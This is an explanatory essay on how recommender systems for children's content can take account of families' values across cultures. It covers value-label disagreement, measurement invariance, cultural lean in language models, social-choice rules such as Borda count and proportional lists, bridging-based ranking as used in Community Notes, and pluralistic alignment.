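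Stated values are therefore the better guide if people keep them up to date, but most will not do that on a separate settings page. In *Compass*, Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested a browser extension that lets people update their preferences as they scroll through YouTube Shorts, YouTube's feed of very short videos. Users name something they want to see more of or avoid, and the extension occasionally asks whether a video is an example of what they meant. It also suggests new preferences. For example, if someone watches several clips of video games and then dislikes one, it offers to add games to the list of things to avoid. In the background, it imitates an interested viewer to steer YouTube's algorithm, and it inserts and removes some videos itself.

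Eight people used this version for ten days, while seven used one that left them to open a settings page themselves. People in the first group refined their preferences an average of 11.5 times each. The second group made one refinement in total, and one person in it forgot the tool existed. In the first group, 49.3 per cent of the videos matched something the person had asked to see, compared with 20.3 per cent in the second.

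The groups were small and came from a university, and most of their requests were for topics, such as the history of the Beatles, which are easier to recognise than values. The prompts also made no significant difference to how much unwanted content people saw, so the method is more promising for parents who want to add something to a feed than for those who mainly want to keep something out. The Bangladeshi woman who corrects her mother-in-law's recommendations every few months already does by hand much of what the extension automates, and Barua and colleagues suggest that a parent could use the technique to help shape a child's feed.

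A sensible rule would be to use a person's stated values to decide what kinds of items to recommend, use their behaviour to choose among those items, and ask them when the two keep conflicting. Asking the father about the motorbike videos would give the system more information than another hour of his viewing, since he may answer that he enjoys them and wants them to stay, or that he would rather see fewer of them.

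The rule works only if people are free to say what they want. A teenager whose parents can read her settings may enter values she does not hold, in which case her behaviour is the more accurate record. Asking her why her settings and behaviour differ could also reveal her real values to them, so the system should ask only on an account that she alone can see.

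## Do value measures mean the same thing in every culture?

A slider for tradition is useful only if the software identifies tradition in the same stories as the user does. A language model supplied the labels for the value-ranked feed, and the feed's designers checked them against the average of several people's ratings. Averaging hides how much those people disagreed. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) studied this disagreement.

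### One post, several readings

The team showed 1,079 people in the United States 30 posts each from X and asked them to rate, from 0 to 6, how strongly each post expressed the 19 Schwartz values. This produced 32,370 ratings of 5,211 posts. The raters had first taken a short training course and a test on what the values meant.

The raters still disagreed often. In one post, someone wrote that not every disability is visible. The raters agreed that it expressed concern for all people and did not express tradition, but they disagreed about whether it expressed humility. Another post described an American football player who thanked his fourth-grade teacher. One rater took it as a reminder to thank people who inspire us and another as a story about success, and both readings are reasonable.

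To measure agreement, the team ranked the 19 values by one person's scores for a post and compared that ranking with another person's.

| One person's scores compared with | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without extra training | 0.165 |
| Another person's scores | 0.201 |
| The average of the other raters | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o after training on 600 posts that people largely agreed about | 0.294 |
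| The trained model, adjusted to that person | 0.334 |

These figures make people look further apart than they are. Most posts express few values, so most scores are 0. If one person gives a post a single point for humility and another gives it a single point for caring, they agree on 17 of the 19 values, but their correlation is slightly below zero. The figures are better for comparing rows than for judging any single row.

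The untrained model agreed with people even less than people agreed with each other. In the check on the value-ranked feed, GPT-4o had come slightly closer to the group's average than a single rater did. These results are compatible because a model's scores can be close to an average and still rank the values in an order that few individuals would choose.

### Adjusting labels to a person

Epstein and colleagues improved the predictions by asking each person 25 extra questions. They chose the questions as follows:

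1. In a preliminary study, 51 people scored the same 30 posts for all 19 values, which gave 570 combinations of a post and a value.
2. The team used a statistical method called principal component analysis to find the main patterns in how the raters differed. Twenty-five patterns accounted for 86 per cent of the disagreement.
3. For each pattern, they took the combination that showed it most strongly and turned it into a question, such as how far a particular post reflects caring.

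A separate model for each value then used a person's 25 answers and the trained GPT-4o's scores to predict how that person would rate a new post. The predictions agreed with people's own ratings 66 per cent better than another person's ratings did, and 28 per cent better than the average of the other raters did.

Most of the improvement over the original GPT-4o came from the general training, which raised the correlation from 0.165 to 0.294. The personal step added 0.040. Some of that gain may come from extra data, since the personal step used ratings of 3,000 posts and the general training used only 600. The tests included new posts but not new people, so the personal step might work less well for a parent who has answered the 25 questions and rated nothing else.

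Raters disagreed most about caring, humility and dependability. For caring, a typical rater's score differed from the others' average by 1.6 points, compared with 1.2 for tradition and 0.4 for personal security, which most people scored 0 because it rarely appeared. Yet none of the 25 questions is about humility, because the procedure selected the combinations that best captured the disagreement, whether or not they covered every value.

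A label also partly reflects the labeler's own values. For eight of the 19 values, including achievement and societal security, how strongly people held the value helped predict how much of it they saw in a post.

### Would raters in other countries disagree more?

Everyone in the study lived in the United States, but non-Americans disagree in this way too. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026), 12 people read 1,000 short Russian texts and chose the main value in each from Schwartz's original list of ten. Two people judged each text, and they picked the same value 62.4 per cent of the time, compared with about 10 per cent expected by chance. Two language models had already agreed on a main value for every text, so these texts were probably clearer than ordinary posts.

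Comparing countries requires people in different places to read the same thing. For *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) translated plot summaries of 14 novels, each from a different country, into 14 languages. For each story in each language, three people wrote down its moral, and software scored how similar the resulting 588 morals were in meaning. When two people read the same story in different languages, their morals had an average similarity of 0.42. The average was only 0.011 higher for two people with the same language and region, a difference that just missed statistical significance (p = 0.054).

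Two readers in one country therefore disagreed about a story almost as much as two readers in different countries. In a separate survey, people slightly preferred morals written by someone from their own region, so culture had some influence. The readers came from an online panel, and people who take paid online surveys may be more alike than people in general. The study still suggests that a company would learn more about how a parent reads stories by asking her 25 questions than by looking up her country.

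### Does the questionnaire travel?

The Schwartz questionnaires raise a similar problem, because people in two countries may give the same answer and mean different things by it. Psychologists call a questionnaire "invariant" if it measures the same thing in the same way in every group. A simple model of an answer shows what can go wrong:

answer = baseline + strength × how much the person holds the value

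Suppose two mothers care equally about tradition, but in one mother's country it is rude to seem indifferent to one's ancestors, so people there rate every statement about customs half a point higher. She scores 5.0 and the other mother scores 4.5. Anyone comparing the two countries' averages would mistake this difference in baseline for a difference in how much people value tradition.

Researchers test for three levels of invariance, each stricter than the one before:

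| Level | What has to match across groups | What it lets researchers compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which statements reflect which value | The general structure of people's values |
| Metric | Also the strength of each link | How a value relates to other things, such as age or behaviour |
| Scalar | Also the baselines | The groups' average scores |

Celsius and kelvin thermometers have metric but not scalar invariance. A rise of ten units is the same on both, but a room that reads 20 in Celsius reads 293 in kelvin.

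Schwartz and Cieciuch (2022) tested the 57-statement questionnaire in 49 cultural groups. The values in three of the four broad groups passed the metric test, including those in conservation, the group that contains tradition. The fourth group, self-enhancement, failed, and came close to passing only after the researchers allowed for statements with very similar wording. Its statements fitted worst in the Philippines, in Ghana and among Arabs in Israel, and generally fitted worse in less developed countries. The researchers suggest that people who face scarcity may have less reason to distinguish between success, wealth and control over others.

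None of the four broad groups passed the scalar test. The researchers concluded that they could not compare averages across all 49 groups, and declined to publish norms because these would be misleading. They added that smaller sets of countries may pass.

Some individual values also did badly on a more basic test of whether people who agree with one statement about a value tend to agree with the others. Humility passed in only four of the 49 groups, and personal security in 16. A slider for humility would therefore have two weaknesses, since people disagree about which posts express it and, in most groups, answer the statements meant to measure it inconsistently.

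The 49 groups also did not cover the world evenly. Most were convenience samples, made up of people who were easy to recruit, many of them young. The only two groups from sub-Saharan Africa, in Ghana and South Africa, answered in English. No group came from Kyrgyzstan, Bangladesh or Pakistan.

Shorter versions of the questionnaire measure values less well. The European Social Survey uses a version with 21 statements. According to *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test*, researchers studying that version could distinguish only seven of the original ten values and could not establish that national averages were comparable. Comparisons between age groups within one country can have the same problem. *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* found that men's and women's scores were comparable, but that different age groups may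 start from different baselines. A grandmother and her grandson could therefore appear to differ more, or less, than they do.

An app can still use the questionnaire to learn one parent's priorities, because it is comparing her answers with each other. But it should not use a country's higher average for tradition as a reason to set a larger tradition bonus there than in another country. A worldwide default based on the order of values that most groups share would avoid that mistake, but it would push down tradition, the value that many devout parents care about most. Tradition ranked 17th of the 19 values by the median of the 49 groups' averages, below hedonism and stimulation.

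### How far do language models lean west?

When a language model assigns the labels, its cultural leanings may affect them too. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises an earlier study in which five GPT models gave answers closest to those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Naming a country in the prompt brought later models closer to that country's answers for 71 to 81 per cent of countries. But the earlier study used the two-dimensional map of values that critics blame for some of the apparent bias.

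*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) avoids the map by comparing models with individual people. The researchers asked ten commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, questions from the European Social Survey and compared their answers with those of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. To score each question, they divided the gap between the model's answer and the person's by the number of options, then subtracted the result from 1. If a person answers 5 on a six-point scale and the model answers 2, the score is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5.

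The models were closest to people in Sweden and furthest from people in Bulgaria. They also matched richer, better educated and less religious people more closely. Among religious groups, they were closest to Protestants and furthest from Muslims. These gaps are consistent but not large. The gap between Sweden and Bulgaria was 0.09, or about half a point on a six-point question, and the score for Muslims was 0.035 below the overall average.

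Wightman and colleagues acknowledge that the religious gap may come largely from questions about gender equality and gay rights. They left out eight questions that at least one model refused to answer, several of them on controversial topics, so the real gap could be wider. They also asked every question in English.

Even a well-measured lean in a model's survey answers may not predict what the model does in another task. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) found that only three of 14 tests of models' values came with reliability statistics. It describes one study in which models' answers to a Schwartz questionnaire had almost no relation to how the same models completed everyday situations in their own words (median rank correlation 0.04). In the paper's own test of 20 models, details such as the role a model played could move its score by more than a fifth of the scale,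 although the order of the models stayed broadly the same. It is therefore safer to say which of two models leans further towards Western values than to put a number on how far either one leans.

A children's app needs a model to interpret stories. Wu and Piper compared the morals that people drew from stories with those given by GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and five smaller models, which they told to answer as a native speaker from the reader's country. The two large models' morals varied much less between languages than people's did. For one story, GPT-4o used the word "justice" in 12 of the 14 languages. For a Korean novel, a Dutch reader wrote "Fate always finds you", while GPT-4o wrote about selfless love and sacrifice.

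The models overused values that are popular nearly everywhere, such as security and kindness to those close to us, and underused rarer ones, such as power and pleasure. This shift towards a worldwide average is a somewhat different fault from a western bias, and it would hurt an unusual family in Stockholm as well as one in Bishkek. Readers nevertheless preferred GPT-4o's morals to those people had written, so a company that relied on user ratings might never notice that its labels underrepresented the rarer values.

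### Prohibitions and weights

Even with better labels, a weighted sum could not reliably enforce a ban. Suppose a family forbids stories about spirits. The app adds a label that scores each item from 0 to 6 for spirits. The family sets the weight for spirits to −1, the lowest setting on the value-ranked feed, and the weights for tradition and caring to 1. A ghost story that scores 6 for spirits, 5 for tradition and 4 for caring gets a total of 5 + 4 − 6 = 3, so it appears above a counting song that scores 0 for everything.

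With these settings, any story with the full 6 for spirits gets a positive total once its other values add up to 7 or more. To prevent this for every possible story and every setting of the other sliders, the family would need a weight of −19, because the other 19 values, at up to 6 points each, can add up to 114. Even that weight would only move the story to the bottom of the list. Removing it would require a filter.

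Weighted sums suit values as Schwartz describes them in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, as goals that people trade off against each other. Going to church, for example, may serve tradition and conformity at the expense of pleasure and independence. But a Muslim who avoids pork is usually following a norm. She doesn't weigh tradition against taste at each meal, and she would avoid pork however good it tasted.

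Filters depend on the same uncertain labels. If the filter removes everything that scores 1 or more for spirits, the family loses harmless stories that mention a ghost. If it removes only stories that score 5 or more, some real ghost stories get through. The family should choose the cut-off, since it knows which mistake is worse. Some rules don't concern content, such as a ban on screens during the Sabbath, which needs a timer.

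### What the 19 values may leave out

Many religious people would describe their outlook in terms of duty and the sacred, and many families in terms of kinship, but none of these is a separate value among the 19. Schwartz originally put honouring parents and elders under conformity, family security under security, and loyalty under benevolence. A mother who wants stories about what children owe their grandparents would have to raise several sliders, and would also get posts about good manners and national defence.

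Measuring the sacred raises a similar problem. The definition of tradition covers cultural, family and religious traditions together, so a prayer and a recipe for plum cake can get the same score. A believer may not think the two belong on the same scale.

Other researchers have divided values differently. The rival questionnaire in *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* lists religiosity and belonging as separate values. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures* reports that psychologists also have separate scales for filial piety, the duty of children to honour and care for their parents.

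In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz addresses whether his list of basic values leaves any out. Local researchers in 18 countries added items they thought the survey lacked. Answers to the new items correlated with answers to the items for existing values, as he had predicted, and no additional basic value emerged. He accepts that nobody can prove such a list complete.

This is good evidence that the list covers people's broad motives, but weaker evidence that it is detailed enough to rank stories. If people who care about prayer also tend to care about old recipes, a survey will group the two, but a parent choosing a bedtime story still needs to tell them apart.

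The story morals in Wu and Piper's study suggest that the list misses a good deal of what stories, at least, contain. GPT-4o sorted the morals into the ten original values and classed 35.9 per cent of those written by people as fitting none of them. Gemini, given the same instructions, classed 4.8 per cent that way, so the true share is unclear. Both models classed nearly all the morals written by language models as fitting the list, so a company that tested its labels on model-written text would overestimate how well they work.

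### Assigning values by nationality or religion

A company could try to respect cultural differences by giving each group its own settings, such as more weight on tradition for Muslims and more on independence for Swedes. This has some appeal when a user is new and the system has no other information about her, because she would otherwise get a default that reflects the majority.

A group label is a poor guide to an individual's values. In the study by Wightman and colleagues, country alone explained between 7 and 28 per cent of the variation in how closely people's answers matched a model's. Adding 15 facts about each person, including religion, education and income, raised this to between 28 and 43 per cent, still less than half. For most of the models, country explained less of the variation on the questions taken from Schwartz's questionnaire.

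Psychologists disagree about how much people's values depend on their nation. Wightman and colleagues cite Fischer and Schwartz, who argued in 2011 that values vary much more within countries than between them, and Akaliyski and colleagues, who replied in 2021 that nations are powerful cultural units that people organise their lives around. Both could be right, since a nation can influence everyone in it and still contain people whose values differ widely. An app that chooses a story for one child has to take those differences into account.

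Group settings do the most harm to people who differ from their group. The Bangladeshi mother and son who disagreed about whether she could travel alone would both receive "Muslim" settings, and whoever wrote those settings would have taken a side. A teenager who has stopped believing would get more of the religious content she is trying to get away from, and she might not know why, because the system never asked her what she believed.

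Guessing a family's language is less risky than guessing its moral outlook. If an app offers cartoons in Kyrgyz to a family in Kochkor that prefers Russian, the parents will notice at once and can change the setting. But they may never find out if the app ranks stories about independent girls lower because the family is Muslim. Companies could reasonably use location to suggest a language, and apply moral settings only for people who choose them.

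### Building categories with a community

Another approach is to ask the people concerned which categories matter before measuring anything, as Escher and colleagues did in Kyrgyzstan. They point out that audits often use American categories, such as Republican and Democrat or white and non-white, which may mean little elsewhere. They started from the fears of Kyrgyz parents, which led them to measure the language of children's videos. A standard list of values would not have suggested this, because it does not include language.

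It took months of fieldwork with families and more than 21,000 manual labels. The result also did not transfer to Algeria, where an attempt to repeat the audit failed.

Working with a community does not settle who speaks for it. Escher and colleagues acknowledge that as researchers they have more power to speak than the people they studied. Their question came from caregivers, and a child who loves Russian cartoons might have asked a different one. A category that most parents endorse can still misdescribe some families.

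Epstein and colleagues paid 1,079 raters $15 each for about an hour, or roughly $16,000 in total, which is very little for a large platform. A company could repeat the exercise in Bishkek with local parents and videos. The parents' disagreements would probably produce a different set of 25 questions, and the parents could add or reject labels before anyone rated a video. The fieldwork needed to learn what to ask about is slower and more expensive than the rating.

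Local categories also make it harder to compare countries. A regulator cannot tell whether YouTube serves Kyrgyz families as well as Algerian ones when one group measures language and the other measures something else. Platforms would need a few shared measures, such as whether families can find videos in their own language and whether their filters work. They could leave it to each community to define what counts as respectful, sacred or traditional.

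## How should a system combine values that conflict?

Personal settings let a family that wants stories about the prophets and a family that wants stories about wizards have separate feeds, but some decisions have to be the same for both. A service needs a default for the many people who have chosen nothing. It has one budget for licensing and dubbing, and no personal setting can bring up a story the service never bought. Several people may share a screen, or live with someone else's choice, as when a teacher picks books for a class in Burke and colleagues' example. Moderators apply one set of safety rules to everybody. In each case, somebody has to turn many people's values into a single decision, and reasonable ways of doing so give different answers.

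### Seventy households and thirty

Suppose a children's app serves 100 households and needs a default list of ten stories. Seventy households rate stories about wizards (type A) at 1 and stories about the prophets (type B) at 0. The other thirty rate type A at 0 and type B at 1. All 100 households rate animal stories (type C) at 0.6.

The simplest rule ranks each type by its average rating. A scores 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, C scores 0.6 and B scores 0.3, so wizards fill all ten places. This follows the utilitarian idea that the best choice produces the most total satisfaction, regardless of who gets it.

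A proportional rule gives each group a share of the list that matches its share of the households, so the list has seven A items and three B items. The justification is that people are entitled to influence in proportion to their numbers, as in a parliament elected by proportional representation.

A worst-off rule scores each type by the rating of the less satisfied group. A and B score 0 and C (animals) scores 0.6, so animals fill the list. John Rawls defended a similar principle for distributing income and opportunity, judging an arrangement by how it treats the people who do worst under it.

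The table shows how satisfied the households are with each list, along with a fourth list that none of the three rules picks.

| List | Average rating by the 70 | Average rating by the 30 | Average over all 100 | Best story for the 70 | Best story for the 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten A | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 1 | 0 |
| Seven A, three B | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.58 | 1 | 1 |
| Ten C | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
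| Three A, seven C | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 1 | 0.6 |

The choice of rule depends partly on how families use the app. If children watch everything on the list, the proportional list does badly. Three wizard stories and seven animal stories would suit both groups better, because proportional shares ignore what the groups have in common. But if a child picks one story and skips the rest, only the best story matters, and the proportional list is the only one of the four that gives every household a story it rates at 1.

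### Where the three rules fail

Under the average rule, the thirty households get nothing today and will get nothing tomorrow, because their numbers will be the same. The rule is also sensitive to small changes in ratings. If everyone rated animal stories at 0.71 instead of 0.6, animal stories would replace all ten wizard stories.

The proportional rule doesn't distinguish between the reasons for a rating of 0. The seventy households may just find stories about the prophets dull, in which case three such stories waste a little space. But if the thirty believe that their faith forbids stories about magic, seven wizard stories wrong them in a way that three stories about the prophets cannot make up for. Small groups also miss out, since four households in a hundred are entitled to less than half a place. And some decisions cannot be divided proportionally, since only one story can be at the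 top of the screen at a time.

The worst-off rule would still fill the list with animals even if everyone rated them at 0.05, and nobody would have much reason to open the app. The rule also gives great power to anyone treated as a group. If a single household rated animal stories at 0 and the app treated it as its own group, every type would score 0 and the app could not use the rule to choose between them.

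Revel, Milli and colleagues (2025) propose a compromise in *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere*. The team, most of whom work at Meta, keeps whatever score a platform already uses but adds a minimum guarantee taken from research on electing committees. If a service picks ten items for 100 users, any ten or more users who all approve of the same item count as a group, and at least one of them must approve of something on the list. A list of nine A and one B would meet this requirement. By the average rule's measure, it scores 6.6, about 6 per cent less than the 7 for ten A. The service does not need to record anyone's religion, because the groups are defined by what people approve of.

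This guarantee can greatly reduce the list's score in the worst case. But Revel and colleagues prove that the loss is limited if users fall into a few groups and each group has at least one item that all its members approve of. With two groups and ten places, the list keeps at least 80 per cent of the best possible score.

They tested the method on comments about campus protests from two online sessions with about 300 participants each. For each of ten questions, software picked eight comments. When it picked the most widely approved ones, 18 per cent of participants approved of none of the eight. The guarantee cut this to 5 per cent and lowered the total approval score by about 5 per cent. These figures are encouraging, but participants had voted on only a small set of comments, and software predicted the rest of their votes. Nobody showed the new lists to users. The guarantee is also weak,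 since a group counts as represented if one of its members likes one item.

### Arrow's theorem

Social choice theory is the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. Its most famous result, which the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951, concerns rules that take everyone's ranking of three or more options and produce a single ranking. Arrow asked for four things that sound modest:

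- The rule works whatever rankings people hold, and always produces a consistent order from first to last.
- If everybody ranks wizards above animals, so does the result.
- Whether wizards or animals come higher in the result depends only on how people rank those two, and not on what they think of the prophets.
- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

He proved that no rule can meet all four conditions.

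Majority voting can produce a circular ranking even when each voter's ranking is consistent. Suppose one family ranks stories about wizards first, then prophets, then animals. A second ranks prophets, animals, wizards, and a third ranks animals, wizards, prophets. Two of the three prefer wizards to prophets, two prefer prophets to animals, and two prefer animals to wizards, so no kind of story comes first. This cannot happen with the seventy and thirty households, because there are only two groups and the larger one wins every vote.

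A recommender can show different stories at different times, an option a parliament usually lacks. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe a method called a maximal lottery. It sets the odds of showing each option so that, on average, no other way of choosing would beat it in a majority vote. For the three families above, each type of story would come first a third of the time. For the seventy and thirty households, stories about wizards would always come first, because they beat both alternatives. The lottery therefore settles circular votes fairly but doesn't help a permanent minority.

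Another way to avoid Arrow's theorem is to use ratings instead of rankings, as the average rule does, because the theorem does not cover rules that compare how strongly different people feel. This assumes that one household's 0.6 means the same as another's, and the Schwartz questionnaires failed a similar test of comparability across 49 cultural groups. A service that averages ratings from Bishkek and Stockholm may favour the city whose residents give high ratings more readily.

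The theorem implies that a company cannot defend its ranking by saying that it simply added up what people wanted, because somebody chose which of the four conditions to give up. It does not show that all rules are equally bad, or that groups can never decide sensibly.

### The voting rule inside a trained model

Sometimes nobody deliberately chooses a rule for combining values. Developers often train language models by showing people two answers and asking which is better. They pool the replies, train a second model to score answers in line with them, and then adjust the language model to produce answers that score well. Such a model might later label how strongly a story reflects tradition or draw up a default list of recommendations.

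Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved what the scores amount to when the training data do not record who made each comparison. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, they rank options by Borda count, a voting rule named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. With three options, each voter gives two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their last. The result for the 100 households is:

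- A: 70 × 2 + 30 × 0 = 140
- C: 70 × 1 + 30 × 1 = 100
- B: 70 × 0 + 30 × 2 = 60

This is the same order the average rule gives, but for a different reason. If everyone rated animal stories at 0.95, the average rule would put them first. The Borda count would not change, because the seventy would still prefer wizards and the comparisons record only which story each household prefers. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college-advice chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most prefer not to read about grants for poor students, so the chatbot learns to leave the grants out. This helps the majority a little but harms the poorer students a great deal. The researchers also prove that no method can always recover average satisfaction from such comparisons.

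When opinion splits into more camps, Borda count tends to pick something bland. Suppose camps of 40, 30 and 30 households each have a different favourite among four types, and all rank animals second. Animals get 200 points, and no favourite can get more than 180. The result could be a fair compromise or a dull one, depending on how much the households like animals, which the comparisons do not measure.

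Adding near-copies of a story can make the original win. Suppose a studio uploads four versions of its story about the prophets, and everyone thinks the original is slightly better than the second version, the second better than the third, and so on. There are now six stories to rank, so a first place is worth five points. The wizard story gets 70 × 5 = 350 points. The original story about the prophets gets 70 × 3 + 30 × 5 = 360 and wins, although 70 per cent of households prefer the wizard story. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to items with many close neighbours, but somebody has to decide how similar items must be before their weight is reduced.

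People can also gain by lying about their preferences. If the thirty households pretended to like animals best, C would rise from 100 points to 130, still below A's 140. With 34 such households, the lie would work.

A step that an engineer thinks of as cleaning up the data can change the voting system. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers reduce the replies about each pair to a majority verdict before training, which replaces Borda count with a rule that counts how many head-to-head contests each option wins. They also report a proof that a model that must score everything with one limited formula can rank X below Y even when everyone prefers X, which no standard voting rule would do.

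The Borda result applies when a system uses a single score for everybody. A recommender that uses a child's viewing history does not pool her preferences with everyone else's in this way, so the result matters most for defaults and for the language models that label stories.

Two remedies look practical. The first, used by Siththaranjan and colleagues, is to train a model to give each option a range of scores instead of one. For the 100 households, a wizard story would get a wide range and an animal story a narrow one, so the company could see a disagreement that an average would not show. The second is to ask each person more than one question and keep that person's answers together. Halpern and colleagues report that, under fairly mild assumptions, two comparisons per person can reveal what kinds of voters there are and how common each kind is, but one comparison per person cannot. A company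 could then apply whichever rule it chose, including the worst-off rule.

### Favouring what both sides approve of

Bridging-based ranking favours items that get approval from people who usually disagree. The best-known example is Community Notes, in which users of X write short notes that correct or add context to misleading posts. Other users rate the notes, and X uses the ratings to decide which notes are helpful enough to publish. Until March 2022, a note needed support only from a majority of raters. Since then, it has needed support from raters with different points of view.

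The software works out who disagrees with whom from the ratings alone. Leaving out two terms for how generous raters are, it fits this formula:

predicted rating = the note's general appeal + rater's position × note's position

The model places raters and notes on a single line, with 0 as neutral. If a rater and a note are on the same side, the product of their positions is positive, which raises the predicted rating. X judges a note mainly by its general appeal, the appeal that remains after the model accounts for people favouring their own side.

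The same formula works for stories. If the seventy households are at +1 and the thirty at −1, wizard stories fit the ratings exactly with a general appeal of 0.5 and a position of +0.5, since 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for the seventy and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for the thirty. Stories about the prophets have the same appeal and a position of −0.5. Animal stories have a higher appeal, 0.6, and a position of 0, so they come first. Bridging gives the same answer here as the worst-off rule, and the larger group's extra forty households don't affect the result.

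There is decent evidence that the method finds common ground. In surveys reported in *Birdwatch* (2022), which describes the original system under its earlier name, people of different political affiliations found the system's notes more helpful than notes picked without bridging. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, concluded that the switch from majority rule made the process less polarised. But X announced the new rule to raters in a banner, so some may have changed how they rated to get notes published.

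Evidence that bridging changes people's attitudes is thinner. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* tested five new rankings, one of which replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both average Republicans and average Democrats would find valuable. Across all five rankings, the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-point scale, and people reported slightly fewer good experiences online. The ranking based on approval from both parties had no statistically significant effect on polarisation by itself, but it used predicted approval, whereas Community Notes uses real ratings. Another ranking, which moved up posts showing qualities such as compassion and reasoning and moved down insults and moral outrage, reduced polarisation by itself. A version that only moved posts up had no significant effect.

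Platforms have begun to apply the idea beyond fact-checking. Facebook has used it to rank comments, according to Revel and colleagues. In June 2025, X began a pilot to find posts that people with different perspectives like, Axios reported in *X piloting new program to elevate content users agree on* (2025). But X said the ratings would not affect how many people saw a post, according to Social Media Today.

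### What bridging can bury

Revel and colleagues use two sets of basketball fans to illustrate the main objection to showing only content that all sides like. Such a feed for Celtics and Knicks fans may fill up with posts about one former player who was on both teams. In their test on protest comments, 15 per cent of participants agreed with none of the selected comments, even though left, centre and right had all approved of them.

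Bridging would probably disadvantage a minority language. Children who speak Kyrgyz and children who speak only Russian can both follow a wordless cartoon, so a bridging feed would tend to favour it over a folk tale in Kyrgyz. Wordless videos had already overtaken Kyrgyz ones in the YouTube audit, and bridging might widen the gap.

A minority's concerns can also be true and still fail to win support from the other side. *Community Notes* (2025) notes that bridging may neglect factual claims that people can verify but still dispute. Similarly, a warning that a popular cartoon mocks a small religion could fail to win support if most viewers had never noticed the mockery.

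The system also has to identify which divisions to bridge. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, refitted the Community Notes formula to 212.9 million ratings and found that raters divided in two largely independent ways. The main division was between left and right. The second seemed to reflect how far people trust institutions such as health agencies and the mainstream news. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided left from right, X had published 71.5 per cent of those that were neutral on the second division, but 11.7 per cent of those furthest from neutral.

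X may still have been right to reject these notes. They scored low on general appeal in both versions of the formula, and some may just have been less helpful. But a system that places people on a single line cannot record that a note has strong support from people who distrust institutions, on both left and right. It could miss religion in the same way. A devout socialist and a devout conservative might agree about a children's story, but software that places them only by their politics could not record that they share a faith.

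In small language communities, the more basic obstacle is that too few people rate notes. X published 7.76 per cent of Greek notes, against 10.85 per cent of notes worldwide. When Andreou and Sirivianos compared notes with similar numbers of ratings, the Greek figure rose to 11.68 per cent, and only Hindi remained below the worldwide rate. Recruiting raters would therefore help these communities more than changing the formula. A bridging system for children's videos would likewise need enough Kyrgyz-speaking parents to rate them.

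### Three ways to be pluralist

The rules so far try to produce one answer. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, ask how a system could reflect disagreement instead. They wrote about language models and distinguished three aims, which have become standard terms in the field:

- *Overton pluralism* means showing the whole range of reasonable views. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable.
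- *Steerable pluralism* means faithfully following a particular outlook when someone asks for it.
- *Distributional pluralism* means giving each answer as often as a particular population would give it.

For the app's ten places, they lead to different lists:

| Aim | The list | What somebody still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Some of every type with real support, such as four A, three B and three C | Which outlooks count as reasonable |
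| Steerable | Ten A, ten B or ten C, depending on what the household asks for | Which outlooks people may choose |
| Distributional | Seven A and three B, if each household's favourite counts | Which population to match |

The sliders and typed requests described earlier are attempts at steering. They suit a household that knows what it wants, but they don't settle what the default should be. The distributional list is the same as the proportional list, and it leaves out animals because they are nobody's favourite. It also depends heavily on which population it is matched to. If it were matched to the whole world, an app in Kyrgyzstan would show almost nothing in Kyrgyz.

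Sorensen and colleagues point out dangers in all three. Showing every view can make a fringe opinion look as well founded as a common one. Steering by a broad label such as "Muslim" can produce a stereotype. A system that copies a population will also copy its common prejudices unless somebody screens them out.

### What the tests have found

*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models' answers show the range of views people hold on a question. In the study, 1,208 Americans wrote their opinions on some of 60 questions, including some about religion and family, and then rated how well answers from eight models represented their own view. Participants also voted on one another's statements, and software grouped people who voted alike. A model got credit for representing a group if the group's members rated its answer at least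 4 out of 5 on average.

The eight models represented between 35 and 41 per cent of the groups on average. Choosing the best of their answers for each group raised this only to 69 per cent. On 15 political questions, models that other people had judged more neutral tended to cover fewer views. This is weak evidence because it comes from only seven models, but it is plausible, since a cautious answer in the middle can seem fair and represent hardly anybody. An app that recommends animal stories because they seem safe could make the same mistake. The eight models included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now old, and newer ones may do better.

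*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* found that models covered fewer views once a user had revealed their own belief. This is a reason for a recommender to determine the range of stories on offer before looking at the family's profile.

A full range of outlooks is also hard to define. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) asked 1,125 people how relevant religion was to everyday moral questions and compared their ratings with those of models. The models' ratings were sometimes lower than people's and sometimes higher. A company that relied only on a model to choose which outlooks to include could therefore leave religion out, or include it where few people wanted it.

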